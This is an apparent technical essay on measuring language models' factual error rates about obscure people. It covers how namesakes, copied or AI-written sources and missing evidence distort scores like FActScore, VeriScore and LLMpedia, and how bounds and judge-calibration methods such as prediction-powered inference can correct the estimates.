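FActScore checks each claim separately, so it can confirm different parts of one biography from pages about different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and a man known for American football. A model wrote that Hanley was born in 1936, which is true of the swimmer, and died in 1970, which is true of the other man. Wikipedia supports each claim, so the biography scores 100% even though it matches neither man.

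Chiang and Lee collected 500 such names, each shared by an average of 4.6 Wikipedia entities. They gave models retrieved Wikipedia passages and asked for a biography of the person. They also proposed a modified score that groups the claims a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group, and checks every claim in the group against that page alone. When human annotators applied both scores to two open-weight models that tended to mix people up, the modified score was 8% to 16% lower. Those models are now old, but the original score would have the same flaw with any model that merges two people.

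The modified score depends on the right person having a Wikipedia article. If there is an article on the surveyor who shares the deputy mayor's name but none on the deputy mayor, the judge may check every claim against the surveyor's article.

A judge can often tell namesakes apart if the sources contain enough detail. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on historical records from the Mongol world, including five items in which two different people had exactly the same name. Given only the names, every model failed all five items. When the models were also given evidence such as dates, offices and family relationships, four of them got all five right, and the fifth got four right and abstained on the other. Five items are too few to estimate a success rate. Pages about obscure officials may also lack such details. For example, a list of election results might give only a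 surname and an initial.

A search agent can also settle on the wrong person too early. In a case from *SearchAuditor* (2026), an agent had to identify someone from clues about their education, marriage and treatment on social media. A snippet from a crossword-answers website suggested a name, and the agent gave that person's surname, which was wrong. The agent was answering a question, but a judge that searches the same way to check a claim could make the same mistake.

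### Sources that contain the same error

False claims can also pass because the source is wrong. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia passage that said a film had won several awards for its director, while a Wikipedia table recorded only one. The passage cited a news article that didn't support it. They could spot the mistake because Wikipedia contradicted itself, which is less likely when an obscure person has only one page. If other sites have copied that page, a judge may mistake the copies for independent confirmation.

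The retrieved page may itself have been written by a language model. Suppose a local business directory used a chatbot to write profiles of councillors, and the chatbot guessed that the deputy mayor was born in 1961. If an auditor later tests the same chatbot and it repeats the guess, the search will find the directory and the judge will mark the claim as supported, even though the directory got the date from the chatbot.

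AI-generated text is more common on the kinds of websites that cover local people. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected their estimates for errors by AI-text detectors. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 27.5% among the websites with the fewest important links to them, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, and 11.6% among the most central websites, such as Wikimedia's and the European Union's. Government websites also had a lower share than .com sites, so an auditor who finds a claim on a local council's website has somewhat less reason to suspect that a model wrote it.

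Search-based chatbots cite AI-generated pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detector flagged about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Unlike Visokay and colleagues' estimates, this figure is a raw count of what the detector flagged, so it includes the detector's mistakes.

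Neither study measured how often the AI-written text was false, and the second used questions about general topics rather than rare entities. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention experts' concern that chatbots may rely more on AI-written pages where authoritative ones are missing, but they didn't test whether this happens. As a simple precaution, an auditor can check when a page first appeared. A page from before 2022 is very unlikely to contain a chatbot's guesses, though it can still contain human errors.

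### Sources that disagree

Min and colleagues' scoring assumes that the sources don't conflict. *Blind Men and the Elephant* presents ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions for which that assumption fails. The researchers started from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, and looked for pairs that gave different answers to the same question. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. A model with web search then looked for independent support for each answer, and people reviewed the results.

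The best of 32 models, answering from memory, gave both accounts for only 52.4% of the questions. A model that gives one account may still be right, since only one date of birth for Mother Teresa can be correct. But if it says she was born on 27 August, one page supports the claim and the other contradicts it.

In VeriScore, a judge that found both the supporting page and the contradicting page would label the claim inconclusive, which the merged label counts as unsupported. A judge that stopped at the first page might label the claim supported or contradicted. Only 7 of Song and colleagues' 320 claims had evidence on both sides, but the share would probably be higher for claims from the kind of pages that ElephantBench uses.

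The more common account also has an advantage whether or not it is true. Models were more likely to give both accounts when more documents in the researchers' collection supported the less common one, and less likely when the imbalance was larger. A search engine may also favour the common account because more pages contain it. The model and the judge would then agree on the version websites had copied most often.

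Local government may be especially prone to this. On average, models gave both accounts for 12% of questions about government and civic affairs, compared with 39% of questions about people, organisations and events. The researchers suggest that details such as vote counts and exact dates may appear less often in training data than facts about prominent people.

### Missing evidence counted as error

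The search found nothing about the deputy mayor's birth, so her biography scored 50%. Suppose her birth certificate shows that she was born in Leeds, but in 1963. Then three of the four claims are true, and the error rate is 25%. The two-label score counts the correct birthplace as an error because no web page mentions it.

The size of this effect depends on how much evidence exists. Let *e* be the real error rate, *c* the share of true claims for which the search finds support, and *f* the share of false claims for which it also appears to find support. If the judge reads the evidence correctly, the share of claims it marks unsupported is

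*u* = 1 − *c*(1 − *e*) − *f* × *e*

The table uses a model whose real error rate is 10% for every group of people, and assumes that no false claim finds support.

| Group | True claims with findable support (*c*) | Real error rate (*e*) | Share marked unsupported (*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people | 95% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Regional figures | 70% | 10% | 37% |
| Local officials | 40% | 10% | 64% |

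The model is equally accurate about everyone, but its apparent error rate more than quadruples from the top row to the bottom. An accuracy curve drawn from these scores would fall steeply, entirely because of differences in web coverage.

Namesakes, copied errors and model-written pages increase *f*, the share of false claims that the search appears to support, which makes a model look more accurate. For example, a search might support 95% of a model's true claims and appear to support 20% of its false ones. If half of the claims are false, the judge marks only 42.5% of all claims unsupported. Missing evidence usually makes a model look less accurate, because it lowers *c*, the share of true claims that the search supports. An auditor who sees only *u*, the share of all claims marked unsupported, can't tell which effect is larger, because *c* and *f* are both unknown for rare entities.

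Missing evidence can account for much of the "unsupported" category. Of the 144 claims in Song and colleagues' sample that the merged label would count as unsupported, the search results directly contradicted only nine, or 6%. Many of the others may be false, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that search snippets often can't show whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination.

Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found that a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another seven conflicted with a page as a whole, often because it didn't mention something it should have mentioned if true. One of these claims was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's mentions this. The omission is reasonable evidence against the claim, since both pages would normally list the role. An omission is weaker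 evidence against another of the seven claims, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has donated to charities.

Three more of the 30 were labelling mistakes, typically because the subject's own page omitted a minor fact. For example, the freelancers rejected a claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, a fact that appears on the newspaper's page but not on Arbore's.

In the same study, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in a large collection of training text to 16% for those mentioned least often. Much of the fall is probably real, but some of it may be because rarer people have shorter Wikipedia pages. Perplexity's score also fell, by half, even though it could search the web.

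The labels can also affect how two models compare. Suppose one model writes only the four facts about the deputy mayor that are documented online, and another writes those four plus six true details that appear only in the county archive. The first scores 100% and the second 40%, although neither has made a mistake.

VeriScore's final score also rewards length. It is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of claims that are supported, and the number of supported claims relative to a target for the subject area. Song and colleagues set the target for biographies at 26. A model with four supported claims reaches only 15% of that target, so it scores 27% if it makes no other claims and 22% if it also makes six unsupported ones. A model can hardly do well on this measure when the web contains only four facts about a person. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, now with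 GPT-5 as the underlying model, which may read the evidence better but can't find support that isn't online.

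## How should claims that no source confirms or denies be counted?

When no source confirms or denies a claim, the auditor still has to decide how to count it in the error rate. Suppose, as before, that sources confirm four of ten claims about the deputy mayor and neither confirm nor deny the other six. Dropping the six gives an error rate of 0%, and counting them as false gives 60%. The auditor could also report the whole range, 0% to 60%. The choice can determine the result for rare entities, but it hardly matters for famous people because few claims about them stay unresolved.

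### An encyclopedia written from memory

LLMpedia counts unverifiable claims separately and on a large scale. Saeed and Razniewski had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles without web search. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million, and a DeepSeek model and Llama 3.3 70B wrote most of the rest. As in the GPTKB crawls, the first subject was Vannevar Bush, and names from each article became the next subjects after software removed duplicates and generic terms such as "engineer".

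Saeed and Razniewski then checked 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article and judged them against one of two tiers of evidence: the subject's Wikipedia article, or pages from websites that score at least 60 out of 100 for quality. The second tier can cover subjects absent from Wikipedia. Saeed and Razniewski assigned scores to 133 websites, including Britannica and the BBC. Other sites ending in .gov, .edu or .org get 70 by default, and most of the rest get 35. A town's .gov website could therefore serve as evidence about the deputy mayor, but her local newspaper's .com site probably could not.

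The software searches only for the subject's name, so that the article can't influence the evidence used to check it. But this means it doesn't search for the particular claim. It could miss a page about the town library that lists former staff, even though that page might confirm the deputy mayor's old job.

For an article with N claims, of which s are supported, r refuted and u unverifiable, the scores are:

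- supported share = s ÷ N
- refuted share = r ÷ N
- unverifiable share = u ÷ N
- precision = s ÷ (s + r)

Saeed and Razniewski call the first two the "true rate" and the "false rate", although an unverifiable claim may also be true or false. They calculate each score per article and then average across articles.

These are the results for GPT-5-mini at different distances from Bush. The last four columns cover only subjects that have a Wikipedia article.

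| Links from Bush | Subjects on Wikipedia | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 98.7% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 96.5% |

The unverifiable share rises from 4% to 43%, while the refuted share never exceeds 2%. Even at six links, each subject has its own Wikipedia article, but the article neither confirms nor refutes many of the claims.

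Saeed and Razniewski report that they validated the judge against human annotations and against FActScore. They acknowledge that it still makes some errors.

### The case that evidence runs out and accuracy doesn't

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that outside sources don't cover much of the model's knowledge, and that its output doesn't contain more falsehoods as its subjects become more obscure.

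If the model made up more facts about obscure subjects, more of its claims should conflict with the evidence. But for subjects six links from Bush, Wikipedia still confirms or contradicts 57% of the claims, and almost all of those are supported. The other models show the same pattern. Saeed and Razniewski compared subjects that all three models wrote about with subjects drawn from each model's own collection. Precision was at most 1.1 percentage points lower for the second group, while the supported share was 8 to 15 points lower.

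Unverifiable claims can also turn out to be true when the auditor checks other sources. GPT-5-mini wrote an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a research society. Wikipedia supported four of its ten claims and neither supported nor contradicted the other six, but the second tier of evidence supported five of those six. An auditor who checked only Wikipedia and counted unverified claims as false would have reported an error rate of 60%, even though the two tiers together support nine of the ten claims.

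Saeed and Razniewski are more cautious in the abstract of a later paper about the project's website. They write that the evidence can't distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible hallucination, and warn that some of the subjects may not exist.

### Why sources seldom refute invented details

A source usually refutes a claim by giving a different answer to the same question. If a model gets the year of a deputy mayor's election wrong, the official results contradict it. But if the model falsely claims that she won a gardening prize in 2004, probably no source shows that she didn't.

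LLMpedia's judge never counts a claim as refuted just because no source mentions it. This is sensible for a single claim, but it means that every invented detail nobody has written about counts as unverifiable. The share of refuted claims can then stay flat no matter how many such details the model invents.

Contradicting evidence can be scarce even for false claims that attract a lot of attention. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) studied 75 claims that professional fact-checkers had refuted. The fact-checkers had found directly contradicting evidence for only 20 of them (27%). One of the claims was that half a million sharks could be killed to make a COVID-19 vaccine. No source had reported that the sharks would not be killed, so fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it rested on a false assumption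 about the vaccine's ingredients.

In 49 of the 75 cases, the refutation depended on knowing where the claim came from, such as a satirical article or a misread law. An auditor can't refute a claim this way when a model answers from memory, because the model gives no origin to investigate.

The scarcity of contradicting evidence affects how much a low refuted share proves. Let *d* be the share of a model's false claims that the evidence contradicts. If the judge never refutes a true claim, then

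false share = refuted share ÷ *d*

Suppose the share of claims that sources refute falls from 2% for well-known subjects to 1% for obscure ones. If *d*, the share of false claims that sources refute, is 50% for both, the false share falls from 4% to 2%. If *d* falls from 50% to 5% because fewer pages exist to contradict the model, the false share rises from 4% to 20%. Saeed and Razniewski's interpretation holds only if *d* doesn't fall much as subjects become more obscure, and they didn't measure *d*. The 27% from fact-checking can't be used instead, since political and medical rumours differ from invented details in a biography.

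Steady precision doesn't show how accurate a model is on claims that no source confirms or denies. As with officials whose birth years are on record, the model may have learned a claim from the same page the auditor uses to check it. A model could be right about nearly everything in such pages and wrong about nearly everything else, and its precision would still be high.

### How many claims could be false?

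An auditor can calculate the possible range without knowing *d*. Saeed and Razniewski randomly sampled 1,000 GPT-5-mini articles, of which 433 were about subjects absent from Wikipedia, and found usable web evidence for 311 of those subjects. The evidence supported 57.6% of the claims about these 311, refuted 0.6% and left 41.8% unverifiable.

Let *q* be the share of the unverifiable claims that are false. Then

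false share = 0.6% + *q* × 41.8%

The data are consistent with any false share from 0.6%, if none of the unverifiable claims are false (*q* = 0), to 42.4%, if all of them are (*q* = 1).

This range leaves out the 122 subjects for which the search found no usable evidence, and every claim about them is unverifiable. If each subject has the same number of claims, the supported share for all 433 subjects is 57.6% × 311 ÷ 433, or 41.4%. The same calculation gives a refuted share of 0.4%, which leaves 58.2% unverifiable. The false share could therefore be from 0.4% to 58.6%.

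| Assumption about unverifiable claims | False share, 311 subjects with evidence | False share, all 433 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None are false | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| They are false as often as settled claims | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Half are false | 21.5% | 29.5% |
| All are false | 42.4% | 58.6% |

In the second row, 0.6 ÷ (57.6 + 0.6) gives 1.0%. The published precision of 98.3% implies 1.7% instead, because averaging by article gives extra weight to claims in articles where the evidence settles few claims.

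The same method gives a range of 0.9% to 43% for the whole random sample, including subjects on Wikipedia. Some rows of the table are more plausible than others, but we can't tell from LLMpedia's verdicts alone which is closest to the truth. Some of the 122 subjects without evidence may be invented, in which case almost everything the model wrote about them is false.

An earlier version of LLMpedia's results shows how much a single estimate can change. For subjects absent from Wikipedia, Saeed and Razniewski first reported that the evidence supported 63.2% of claims, refuted 11.9% and left 24.9% unverifiable. These figures covered the 292 of 386 subjects that had evidence. The same model wrote the articles and the same judge checked them.

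| | Earlier results | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 11.9% | 0.6% |
| False share if unverifiable claims are dropped | 16% | 1% |
| Range of possible false shares | 11.9% to 36.8% | 0.6% to 42.4% |

The samples differed, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold drop in the share of claims refuted. Much of the drop probably comes from how the researchers checked the claims. The single estimates differ by 15 percentage points, but the earlier range fits inside the later one.

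The true error rate can also fall outside these ranges, because they assume that the judge's "supported" and "refuted" verdicts are correct. The maximum is too low if some supported claims are false, perhaps because a page was about someone with the same name, and the minimum is too high if some refuted claims are true. Chance differences between samples add more uncertainty.

### What each way of counting assumes

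An auditor who drops the unverifiable claims and uses the rest to estimate an error rate for all claims assumes that both groups are false equally often, which statisticians call *missing at random*. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that this assumption is rarely credible unless an experimenter has randomly decided which data are missing. The facts about a deputy mayor that reach the web are not chosen at random. Facts are also more likely than fabrications to leave records, so an auditor will probably settle a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones.

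Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, provide data on how many claims an audit could lose by dropping the unresolved ones. They extracted 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Three professional annotators checked each claim against up to ten web pages. If any annotator found evidence that settled a claim, that verdict overrode the others' "not enough information". Even so, 559 claims (29%) remained unresolved, although all but two of the 1,913 had at least one page to check.

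Niwa and colleagues report that 21% of the settled claims were refuted, which they accurately describe as the rate for verifiable claims. It would be a mistake to quote this as the error rate for everything the models wrote. Excluding opinions and other statements that can't be true or false, that rate could be anywhere from 14% to 47%, depending on how many of the unsettled claims are false.

Counting unverifiable claims as false assumes that the search would have found support for every true claim. VeriScore puts contradicted and unverifiable claims under one label, "unsupported", so an auditor who treats the share of unsupported claims as an error rate is making this assumption. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used VeriScore to test ways of training models to be more accurate. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 of the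 claims, also treating unverifiable claims as unsupported. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. VeriScore therefore rejects many claims that people reading the evidence would accept.

How many claims count as supported also depends on the source of evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers. The ranking of the models also changed. An auditor who treated unsupported claims as false would have reported a much higher error rate for the same biographies after switching to Wikipedia.

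Rejecting a claim because no source confirms or denies it can still make sense for other purposes. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) uses one "refute" label both for claims that evidence contradicts and for claims that lack substantial evidence. The label therefore means that there is not enough reason to accept a claim, which doesn't imply that the claim is false. A journalist deciding whether to print the deputy mayor's year of birth could reasonably use the same standard. An auditor who counts these labels measures the share of claims that nobody should print without further checking, which may be much higher than the share that are false.

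Partial credit also contains a hidden assumption. *Nomad* (2026), which describes a system that writes reports with citations, gives a claim a score of 0.25 if the software can't retrieve any of its cited sources. An auditor who used that score as the probability that an unverifiable claim is true would be assuming that 75% of such claims are false. The estimated share of false claims for LLMpedia's 311 subjects would then be 0.6% + 0.75 × 41.8%, or 32%. That might be a reasonable guess, but the auditor should tell readers that it is a guess.

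Reporting the full range requires no assumption about the open claims. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls such limits "worst case bounds", because they include every value consistent with the observed data. The distance between the limits equals the share of data that is missing. For LLMpedia's 311 subjects, the limits are 0.6% and 42.4%, and the 41.8-point difference is the unverifiable share. Checking ten times as many articles in the same way would reduce sampling error but leave the range about as wide, because about the same share of claims would stay open.

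A range of 0.4% to 58.6% is of little help to someone choosing a chatbot, but it does show that they shouldn't rely on a reported error rate of 1%. People often object that such ranges are too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped to propose a similarly cautious approach to missing survey answers in 1954, then played it down in 1977 because the resulting limits on error were so large. Manski replies that a wide range shows how little the data establish on their own, and that a more precise answer has to come from extra assumptions. Conclusions become less credible as those assumptions get stronger, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

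### Evidence that would narrow the range

Each open claim an auditor settles narrows the range of possible error rates, either by lowering the maximum if the claim is true or by raising the minimum if it is false. In the article about the research society's annual meeting, the second tier of evidence cut the range from 0%–60% to 0%–10%. But Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 per claim, and their annotators still left 29% of the claims open.

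Recording why each claim stayed open also helps. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) shows that separating kinds of missing data can produce narrower ranges. LLMpedia's software already detects pages that it can't read because of a paywall or a failed download. A failed download probably has little to do with whether a claim is true, so it's fairly safe to assume that the affected claims are missing at random. Suppose such failures accounted for 10 of the 41.8 percentage points. If 1% of those claims were false, the same rate as among the settled claims, the range for the 311 subjects would narrow from 0.6%–42.4% to 0.7%–32.5%. An auditor shouldn't make the same assumption about claims that the available pages neither confirm nor deny.

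A missing entry in a complete official register is evidence against a claim. An auditor could therefore choose claims about elections and offices, which such registers can settle, rather than claims about hobbies or prizes. The resulting error rate would apply only to claims about elections and offices.

Another approach is to compare groups that differ in how much the auditor can check but not in how much the model could have learned. Suppose two counties have equally obscure officials, and one put its archive online after the model's training ended, so only the auditor could have used it. The share of false claims about that county is between 25% and 35%. For the other county, where most claims can't be confirmed or denied, it is between 1% and 60%. If the model is equally accurate about both counties, the true share must lie in both ranges, so it is between 25% and 35% for each county.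 Manski describes this method of combining ranges for medical data. Here it would fail if the county that could afford to digitise its archive also had better websites during the model's training.

An auditor could also estimate *d*, the share of false claims that the evidence contradicts, by planting errors in articles about obscure people, as Obeso and colleagues did in Wikipedia passages. The auditor would then count how many errors the judge marks refuted and how many it marks unverifiable. The planted errors should include invented details as well as altered dates, because an altered date replaces a fact that some source records, which makes it much easier to contradict than an invented prize.

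Language models' guesses might also help. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) studies how to use AI-generated measurements as extra information when outcomes are missing. For example, an auditor might use a second model's estimate of whether each open claim is true. But the auditor would have to assume something about how those estimates relate to the truth, and models are least reliable about the obscure subjects that most open claims are about. Checking a random sample of the open claims in depth, by telephone or in an archive, would give the most direct evidence.

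## How can a few hundred carefully checked claims correct the estimate?

A judge can grade thousands of claims with little effort, but checking one in depth, such as whether a deputy mayor was born in Leeds, may take a telephone call. An auditor can therefore run the judge on every claim and check only a few hundred in depth. The auditor can then use the checked claims to estimate how often the judge is wrong and how many of the unverifiable claims are false, and adjust the total accordingly. This works if the checked claims resemble the rest, but with rare entities they often don't, because the easiest claims to check are about well-documented people.

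A deputy mayor is usually the best source on their own birthplace or former job. A local expert, such as a retired newspaper editor, may be able to settle claims about an old strike. Archives hold council minutes that nobody has put online, and an employer's staff files can supply dates that the person has forgotten. All of these sources have gaps. People misremember, some would rather not explain why they left a job, and an auditor needs permission to see private records.

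### Asking people about themselves

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) used his knowledge of his own life as the answer key. He is a software researcher with no known namesake. Between April 2025 and February 2026, he gave 33 models the same prompt, "biography of Martin Monperrus", and counted the false statements in each biography. Thirteen models made none, GPT-5.1 made two, Gemini 3 Pro made four, Grok 4 made nine, and the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

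An outside checker could easily miss some of the errors. One DeepSeek model credited him with software that only his former students had built. Several models dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008.

These are counts of errors, not error rates. The longest biography, from gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5 nano, which made no errors. Four errors would be an error rate of 10% in a biography with 40 claims, but 40% in one with ten.

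Monperrus also tested whether five models could do the checking. He gave each model a biography and a list of the false statements he had found across all the models, and asked which of those statements the biography contained. He scored the answers on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged errors that were real. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.29 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.93. A model given the list only has to match statements, and it can't detect an error that isn't on the list. The scores therefore don't show how well these models would check a biography of the deputy mayor.

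Testing one person with one prompt also can't show how accurate a model is about people in general. A working academic like Monperrus leaves far more text online than most local officials do, though he considers himself representative of average people rather than celebrities.

Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, compared GPT-4o's guesses about 303 residents of the European Union, across 50 personal attributes, with the participants' own answers. GPT-4o was at least 60% accurate on 11 attributes, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken, and a name is a good clue to several of these. The researchers point out that the model also correctly predicted blue eyes, which are rarer worldwide than brown, but a Finnish name makes blue eyes a reasonable guess. The study shows that an auditor can recruit hundreds of people who know the answers, but it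 reveals less about claims that nobody can guess, such as the year someone was first elected.

Before running such checks, an auditor might want to know whether a model has any real information about a person. Li and Shi (2026) introduced a score for this, called NameRank, in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. They asked 36 models what they knew from memory about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities. Each question included a short description, such as a person's job and field, and an instruction to reply "unknown" if the model didn't recognise the name. A judge with a reference answer credited a response if it contained at least one correct, specific fact that the model couldn't have guessed from the description. An entity's score is the share of models that earned credit.

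Named machine-learning methods averaged 0.92, working researchers averaged 0.40, and gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12. People listed only among the many authors of GPT-5's system card, a report on the model's safety, averaged 0.09.

Some models often replied "unknown", while others always produced a confident biography. Among responses that weren't refusals, 34% earned no credit. Software that compared their wording with the reference answers couldn't reliably identify them, because an invented biography of a computer scientist uses much the same language as a real one. The 34% includes vague answers, and a credited response could contain one true fact and nine false ones, so the figure is not an error rate. Somebody still has to check the claims to learn how many are false.

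### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe how a judge errs. *Sensitivity* is the share of true claims that it accepts, and *specificity* is the share of false claims that it rejects. The claims a judge accepts are a mixture of true ones and false ones that got through:

share judged correct = sensitivity × accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − accuracy)

Solving for accuracy gives

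accuracy = (share judged correct + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. An auditor estimates sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration sample*, a set of claims for which the auditor knows both the judge's verdict and the true answer.

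Suppose a judge accepts 60% of a model's claims about obscure officials. In a calibration sample of claims about famous people, the judge accepted 95% of the true claims (its sensitivity) and rejected 90% of the false ones (its specificity). The corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.50 ÷ 0.85, which is 59%. The correction is small because the false claims the judge accepts roughly offset the true claims it rejects.

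The calibration sample is small, so the auditor knows sensitivity and specificity only roughly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an interval that accounts for both this uncertainty and that from the claims being judged. With 100 true and 100 false claims in the calibration sample, and a very large number of claims graded by the judge, the estimate of 59% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

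Lee and colleagues report that about 200 calibration examples can be enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, but their example is unusually favourable. The judge accepts 30% of answers and has a specificity of 0.70, so the corrected accuracy is 0% and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge accepted 60% of answers, the corrected accuracy would be 50% and the interval about 18 points wide.

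Choosing how many true and false claims to include in the calibration sample can also make the interval narrower. This is hard to do for obscure officials, because the auditor doesn't know whether a claim is true before paying to check it.

### When the judge is worse on rare entities

The estimate of 59% assumes that the judge makes mistakes about obscure officials as often as about famous people. This is unlikely if the judge checks claims against retrieved sources, because its sensitivity then depends on how much has been written about the person. If sensitivity on the obscure officials is really 0.70, the accuracy is 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or 83%, and the model's error rate is 17% instead of 41%.

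Specificity can change too, because the judge may accept more false claims when it reads pages that describe a namesake or copy another page's error. In each row below, the judge accepts 60% of the claims.

| Judge's behaviour on obscure officials | Sensitivity | Specificity | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on famous people | 0.95 | 0.90 | 59% |
| Rejects more true claims | 0.70 | 0.90 | 83% |
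| Accepts more false claims | 0.95 | 0.70 | 46% |
| Does both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 75% |

The interval does not account for this. The auditor would report an accuracy between 55% and 63%, which excludes the other three possibilities. A larger calibration sample of famous people would only narrow the interval.

Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that the judge accepts true answers at the same rate in the calibration sample as in the test, and that the same holds for false answers. They consider this plausible because evaluators normally use the same judge and instructions for both. For rare entities, the evidence available to the judge must also be the same.

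Some evidence suggests that judges behave differently on obscure people, even with a reference answer. Li and Shi had three judges grade the same 538 responses. For named machine-learning methods, GPT-5.1 gave credit to 77% of responses and Gemini 3 Flash to 95%. For little-known researchers, the figures were 18% and 42%. The stricter judge thus gave credit about a fifth less often for the methods, but less than half as often for the researchers. Li and Shi describe the difference as a fairly uniform shift, which is adequate for their purpose because all the judges ranked the groups in the same order, but not for estimating an error rate.

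If each judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same for every group, plotting one judge's acceptance rates against the other's would give a straight line. A line through the lowest and highest groups that Li and Shi report predicts that GPT-5.1 would accept 31% of responses about the researchers and 45% about computer science faculty. It accepted 18% and 28%. The groups probably had only about 60 responses each, so chance may explain part of the gap, but at least one judge's error rates seem to have depended on the kind of entity. An auditor can run this test without knowing any true answers. A straight line wouldn't prove that the judges were reliable, since both could become less accurate on the same groups.

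A weak judge also magnifies other errors, because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. A 3-point error in the share judged correct moves the estimated accuracy by 3.5 points when that divisor is 0.85, and by 10 points when it is 0.30.

Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this correction can fail badly when evaluators reuse one calibration sample for two models. On biology questions from an exam benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. After the correction, it appeared to be 33 points less accurate, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a sensitivity + specificity − 1 of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Giving each model its own calibration sample removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran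 from Gemma being 64 points worse to 53 points better.

An auditor who calibrates on famous people and applies the result to obscure ones takes the same kind of shortcut. Fiedler recommends measuring how much the judge's quality differs between models before sharing a calibration sample across them. The equivalent here would be to measure the judge's quality separately on a set of checked claims about obscure people.

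### Sampling from the claims being judged

Once the auditor is checking claims about obscure people anyway, there is a simpler correction. *Prediction-powered inference* draws the calibration sample at random from the claims being judged and measures how far off the judge's total is:

accuracy = share judged correct, all claims + (share true, sample − share judged correct, sample)

Suppose the judge accepts 60% of 10,000 claims about obscure officials. The auditor draws 200 of them at random and checks each by telephone or in an archive. The judge accepted 118 of the 200 (59%), but 164 (82%) were true. The judge's acceptance rate for the sample was therefore 23 points too low. Without needing to know why the judge rejected so many true claims, the auditor adds 23 points to the original 60% and estimates that 83% of the 10,000 claims are true.

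PPI++, a refined version, relies less on the judge when its verdicts are less informative. For yes-or-no verdicts, it gives nearly the same answer as this calculation. Of the 118 checked claims the judge accepted, 115 (97%) were true, and of the 82 it rejected, 49 (60%) were true. Since the judge accepted 60% of all claims and rejected 40%, the estimate is 0.60 × 97% + 0.40 × 60%, or about 82%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that when the random sample is large and the judge is imperfect, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. PPI++ is more precise still. The table applies their formulas to 200 randomly chosen claims, assuming each judge has graded a very large number of others. Both judges have a specificity of 0.90.

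| Method | Sensitivity 0.95, model 59% accurate | Sensitivity 0.70, model 83% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 checked claims alone | ±6.8 points | ±5.2 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | ±4.2 | ±10.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.7 | ±6.4 |
| PPI++ | ±3.5 | ±4.6 |

With the better judge, all three corrections give a more precise estimate than the 200 checked claims alone. With the weaker judge, two of them make the estimate less precise, and PPI++ improves it only slightly. An auditor of rare entities who has checked a few hundred random claims may therefore gain little from adding the judge's thousands of verdicts.

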